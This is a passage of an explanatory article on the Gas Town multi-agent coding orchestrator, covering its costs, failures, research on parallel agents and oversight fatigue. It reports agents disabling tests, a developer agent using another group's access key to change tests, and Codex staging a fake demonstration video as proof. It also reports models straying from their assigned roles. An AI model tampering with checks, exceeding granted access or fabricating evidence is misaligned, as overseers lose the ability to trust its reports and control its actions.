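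Nobody may stamp their own work. Two friends could still praise each other, and version 0.12.1 of Gas Town added fraud detection for stamps. Yegge (2026) notes in *Welcome to the Wasteland* that the network was unfinished in May, though people could already use it to claim and stamp work. Few developers seem to have adopted it. On Gas Town Hall's project page, the Wasteland's code has 86 stars, compared with 17,800 for Gas Town.

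## Cost, failures and the disagreement over whether Gas Town works

Gas Town's critics doubt that its output is worth what it costs, or that anyone can tell which parts are good. Few deny that it can run many agents at once.

Benn Stancil, who writes about the software industry, makes the first objection in an essay also called Gas Town, published within weeks of the launch. He calls the program an "art project" whose speed mostly produces waste. He argues that if a hundred agents try a hundred approaches, 99 will fail, and that no product should gain features a hundred times faster. Stancil quotes the launch post, in which Yegge admits that some bugs get fixed two or three times and other fixes get lost, but says this doesn't matter as long as huge amounts of work keep moving.

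Bill de hÓra, a software engineer who is building his own agent system, makes the second objection in *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*. When an ordinary program breaks, it usually reports an error in a known place, but an agent that picks the wrong tool, or the right tool at the wrong time, produces a plausible but incorrect result. De hÓra thinks Gas Town does nothing about this, because its first rule is to keep going. He adds that Gas Town leaves every decision to a model, so every decision uses tokens, and that the monitoring agents seem to multiply along with the workers.

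The two objections reinforce each other, because waste is tolerable if somebody can easily pick out the good results, and de hÓra explains why that is hard. But Stancil's picture of a hundred rival attempts doesn't fit Gas Town well, since the Mayor normally gives polecats different tasks. De hÓra thinks Yegge is probably right about the direction and calls Gas Town "a good opening answer" to the problem of coordinating agents.

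Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, was harsher. In *Agent Psychosis*, he called Beads and Gas Town the "complete celebration of slop loops". He later ran his own software factory for a weekend and let the model decide how to organise the work. He found the model "absolutely impressive" but still didn't know how to use it for actual software engineering.

Patrick McKenzie, a software consultant, defends the use of many agents in *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), on his site Kalzumeus. He spent too much time waiting when he used one agent, and he could sensibly run only two or three in a terminal. Then a client, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, showed him Grimm, its internal orchestrator, which runs from two to more than a hundred Claude agents. McKenzie thinks developers understand the method only once they stop writing code altogether, because managing agents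 that start within seconds of a request is a better use of their time. He also cites Stripe, a payments company he advises, where autonomous agents write thousands of the code changes merged each week. He discloses that the hedge fund has a large stake in Anthropic.

This supports running many agents, but only indirectly supports Gas Town, which McKenzie lists among several early experiments. Grimm also leaves a company's tests and review rules unchanged, so a firm can use it without accepting that nobody needs to read the code. However, the firm's reviewers then limit how many agents are useful.

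### Money

The most detailed public bills come from DoltHub, the company that makes the Dolt database. Gas Town runs on Dolt, so DoltHub gains when people use Gas Town, but its engineers published their failures as well as their successes. Dolt's founder, Tim Sehn, wrote *A Day in Gas Town* (2026) and *A Week In Gas Town* (2026) on DoltHub's blog, and a colleague wrote *Two Weeks in Gas Town* (2026).

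| Published | Time in Gas Town | Bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | One hour | About $100 | Four bug fixes, none of them usable |
| March | One week | $3,000 | DoltLite, a version of the SQLite database with Git-style history |
| April | Two weeks | About $6,000 | DumboDB, a prototype clone of the MongoDB database |

Sehn estimated that the January session cost about ten times as much per hour as ordinary Claude Code. In March he used Gas Town for six to eight hours a day, and the cost again worked out to between $75 and $100 an hour. That can be cheap compared with a programmer's salary. Sehn had given himself even odds of getting one version-control feature working by the end of the week, and he had several working on the first day. His colleague thought DumboDB would have taken him several months alone. Neither of them repeated the work with a single agent, so it's unclear how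 much of the benefit came from running many.

By August, Yegge was running 50 to 60 agents in Wheelhouse, a private orchestrator he built after Gas Town. He put his usage at $122,000 a month at API prices, the rates Anthropic charges by the token. He paid about $5,000 because he spread the work over 21 accounts on Claude Max, a flat-rate subscription for individuals. Per agent, that is $2,000 to $2,400 a month at API prices, of which he paid $83 to $100. His $25,000 computer adds about $700 a month to his total if it lasts three years. The per-agent averages are rough, partly because some of his agents run on Sol, an OpenAI model that Claude subscriptions don't cover.

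Without the discount, a company would pay nearly $1.5 million a year for the same fleet. Yegge agrees that no sensible finance chief would approve that, and thinks his way of working won't be cost-effective for most people for another year. The discount also makes waste look almost free, because when an agent repeats a lost job under a flat-rate plan, Yegge pays nothing extra until he reaches a usage limit. A company on API prices would pay for both attempts.

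Sehn expects tools like Gas Town to end flat-rate plans, since there is a limit to how much money a provider can lose on those plans. Ronacher suspects that even the price per token is subsidised. Neither knows Anthropic's costs. A buyer would find it useful to know the API price of each change a team keeps, including the price of discarded attempts, but none of these accounts gives that figure.

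### Lost and wrong work

Yegge told Software Engineering Daily early in 2026 that Gas Town had stalled and runaway workers, and that he had recently had to kill 320 Claude Code processes on his machine. His agents lost two in ten hard problems, which he sometimes recovered and otherwise redid from scratch. If every retry has the same odds, a job takes 1.25 attempts on average, a modest amount of extra work for someone who cares mainly about throughput. Gas Town's *Dolt Storage Architecture* mentions a larger loss, which the project calls "Clown Show #13", in which only the snapshots exported every 15 minutes survived.

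The faults in the DoltHub projects were much harder to see than a lost job. For DoltLite, Sehn asked the agents to replace SQLite's storage layer with the tree structure that lets Dolt compare versions quickly. By four o'clock on the first afternoon, all 87,000 of SQLite's acceptance tests passed. On the third day, the agents wrote tests for the defining properties of the new storage, and those passed too. On the fourth, a performance benchmark showed that the database was slow and crashed. On the fifth, Sehn had Claude compare the code with Dolt's, and Claude found that the agents had left out the part that makes edits fast. Their first repair worked only on trees two levels deep.

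Sehn knew what to ask because he had worked on Dolt for almost eight years. Someone without that experience might well have stopped on the first afternoon.

His colleague on DumboDB had often seen agents disable tests to "resolve" a problem, so he put the code and the tests in separate repositories. He assigned a separate group of agents to each repository and gave each group an access key that worked only for its own. The Mayor then copied the keys into the Beads database. The engineer happened to be watching when a developer agent took the test group's key and used it to change the test repository. When he wrote his account, all but 47 of the 1,422 tests were passing, but he couldn't rule out that agents had tampered with them. He continued anyway and called it "definitely a risk".

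A single agent can mislead its user in the same way. Luu asked OpenAI's Codex to prove that it had found the change that caused a bug, and it produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that the agent had staged the demonstration in an artificial browser environment. So unreliable output isn't an argument against orchestrators in particular, but their advocates still have to show that using many agents instead of one is worth the extra cost.

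Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested this with Codex's built-in subagents, helpers that a main agent can start and give work to. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. Each task was to build a whole program or library, which they scored with tests the agents couldn't see. One setup used a single agent, and the other allowed it to delegate to as many as 20 subagents at a time. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the averages were:

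| Benchmark | Setup | Hidden tests passed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | One agent | 67.7% | $3.02 | 27 minutes |
| NL2Repo | With subagents | 70.6% | $11.56 | 19 minutes |
| ProgramBench | One agent | 76.2% | $5.69 | 39 minutes |
| ProgramBench | With subagents | 77.4% | $18.32 | 40 minutes |

On ProgramBench, two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about seven points on average, so gains of this size mean little for any one job. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. Two later versions of the model gave similar results on ProgramBench.

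Subagents helped more on 16 hard tasks, where they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that gain seems to have come from extra checking. One sentence telling a single agent to start by trying the original program added 6.7 points and raised the cost by 50%, whereas subagents raised it by 275%. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work for longer, subagents added only 2.8 points.

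In much longer runs, agents that restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than agents that continued an old one. This supports Gas Town's use of short-lived polecats. But a developer can get the same benefit by regularly restarting one agent and using something like Beads to preserve the plan between sessions.

Lyu and colleagues had agents cooperate on one program, so their experiment did not test Gas Town's best case. A Gas Town user may have 30 unrelated bugs to fix, which need much less coordination. In Sehn's week, too, parallel agents were valuable while he was adding separate features, but by the fourth day he was debugging with the Mayor alone. Someone could test how far this advantage extends by giving Gas Town and a single agent the same real backlog and having reviewers judge the changes without knowing which system wrote them.

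### Attention

Yegge told Ball that he does get tired and naps throughout the day. He compares himself to a factory manager whose new workers are smart but keep bumping into each other. He wrote about this fatigue in his February 2026 essay "The AI Vampire". Willison quotes its example of an employee who uses AI to work at ten times the normal pace for eight hours a day. The employer captures all the extra value, while the employee ends up exhausted and resented by colleagues. Yegge argued that AI takes over the easy work and leaves people with only difficult decisions, and he thought four hours of agent work a day was more realistic.

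Within an hour, Sehn felt a "palpable sense of stress" as he watched Gas Town, and he closed it after it merged a change that had failed its tests. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March, opens with Gas Town and quotes Sehn's phrase. It reports a survey by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies.

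Researchers use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced it. Overseeing agents was the most tiring kind of use. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that people who did a lot of it described 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload than people who did little.

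Workers with brain fry also made 39% more major errors, according to The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*. Of these workers, 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

These figures fit Yegge's experience but don't establish its cause. People in demanding jobs may oversee more AI and also be more tired for other reasons. The survey also counted tools, so a developer running 20 copies of Claude Code would count as using one tool.

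In a smaller study, *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft's research organisation who run several agents, and found that they typically ran three sessions at once. The researchers then built a planning tool and dashboard and had 16 developers do short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at peak, and found it easier to keep track. But they didn't feel more in control or better able to correct an agent that had gone wrong.

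That supports Yegge's view that better tools let people run more agents. It also suggests that the tools help developers more with following the work than with judging it. Yegge has reduced the number of agents that demand attention in Wheelhouse, where only five deal with people. He still gets more notes each day about changes to his game than he has time to read.

### Why Yegge gave up on Gas Town

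Early in 2026 Yegge thought one or two more generations of models, arriving by about summer, would make orchestrators run smoothly enough for the average developer. He also expected Gas Town to need fewer roles. In May he told the news site The New Stack, "I expected it to get simpler as the models advance, but that didn't happen" (reproduced in his *Steve's Press*).

By then Yegge had stopped using Gas Town. In April, Julian Knutsen and Chris Sells had released Gas City, which breaks Gas Town into parts that people can assemble into their own orchestrators. It includes a package that behaves exactly like the original Gas Town. Yegge (2026) writes in *Welcome to Gas City* that he had moved all his work to Gas City by May.

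In August Yegge explained why Gas Town ended. He wrote that it had worked "brilliantly" up to Claude Opus 4.6, but that Opus 4.7 always tried to do "just two more things" to Gas Town itself before starting real work. Later versions of Opus did the same, he wrote, and Gas Town "effectively burned down". He said it also had other problems but didn't list them.

This diagnosis is Yegge's alone, and parts of his account fit it badly. In the same essay, he says that Gas Town never quite kept its workers going all night and took too much effort to keep running. He also used Gas Town only to build itself, so an agent tinkering with it was working on the same code as an agent doing its job. Someone who used it for a separate project could have told tinkering from real work more easily.

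Other users had noticed in the spring that Claude didn't always follow Gas Town's division of labour. Sehn found in March that it sometimes used its own task list and subagents instead of Beads and polecats, and Yegge told him he saw much the same. In April Sehn's colleague repeatedly had to stop the Mayor from writing code itself. Neither Sehn nor his colleague gave up on Gas Town because of this, and DoltHub's *A Vibe Coded Dashboard* (2026) still called it "a leading agent orchestrator" in June. That was a passing remark from a company with an interest in Gas Town, but it doesn't suggest that other people's installations had collapsed. Running the same backlog through Gas Town with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another company's model would show how much of the trouble Opus 4.7 caused.

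Yegge built Wheelhouse to work on Wyvern, the video game he began in 1996. Eighteen long-lived Fable agents act as department heads and direct the cheaper models. He admits that it is "strangely Gas Town shaped", but says it runs many more agents and is far better organised. He reports that it has worked through more than half of the game's enormous backlog and rewritten its infrastructure. But Wheelhouse and Fable arrived at about the same time, and Opus had failed at work on the game, so much of the improvement may come from Fable.

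Yegge has concluded that reusable orchestrators don't work and that every project needs its own, built into the application. Grimm, an in-house tool that its users reshape by telling it what they want, offers some support for this. Gas City is a compromise, with shared parts that each user arranges differently. Yegge's six-figure consulting fees give him a financial interest in whether this is true.

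A custom orchestrator is a large program to maintain. Yegge's orchestrator, Wheelhouse, grew to about 600,000 lines of code and tests in ten weeks, mostly shell scripts. That is half the size of the code for the game Wyvern. Wheelhouse is growing faster than the game even though Yegge has tried to slow it down, and he says he doesn't know how large it should be relative to the game.
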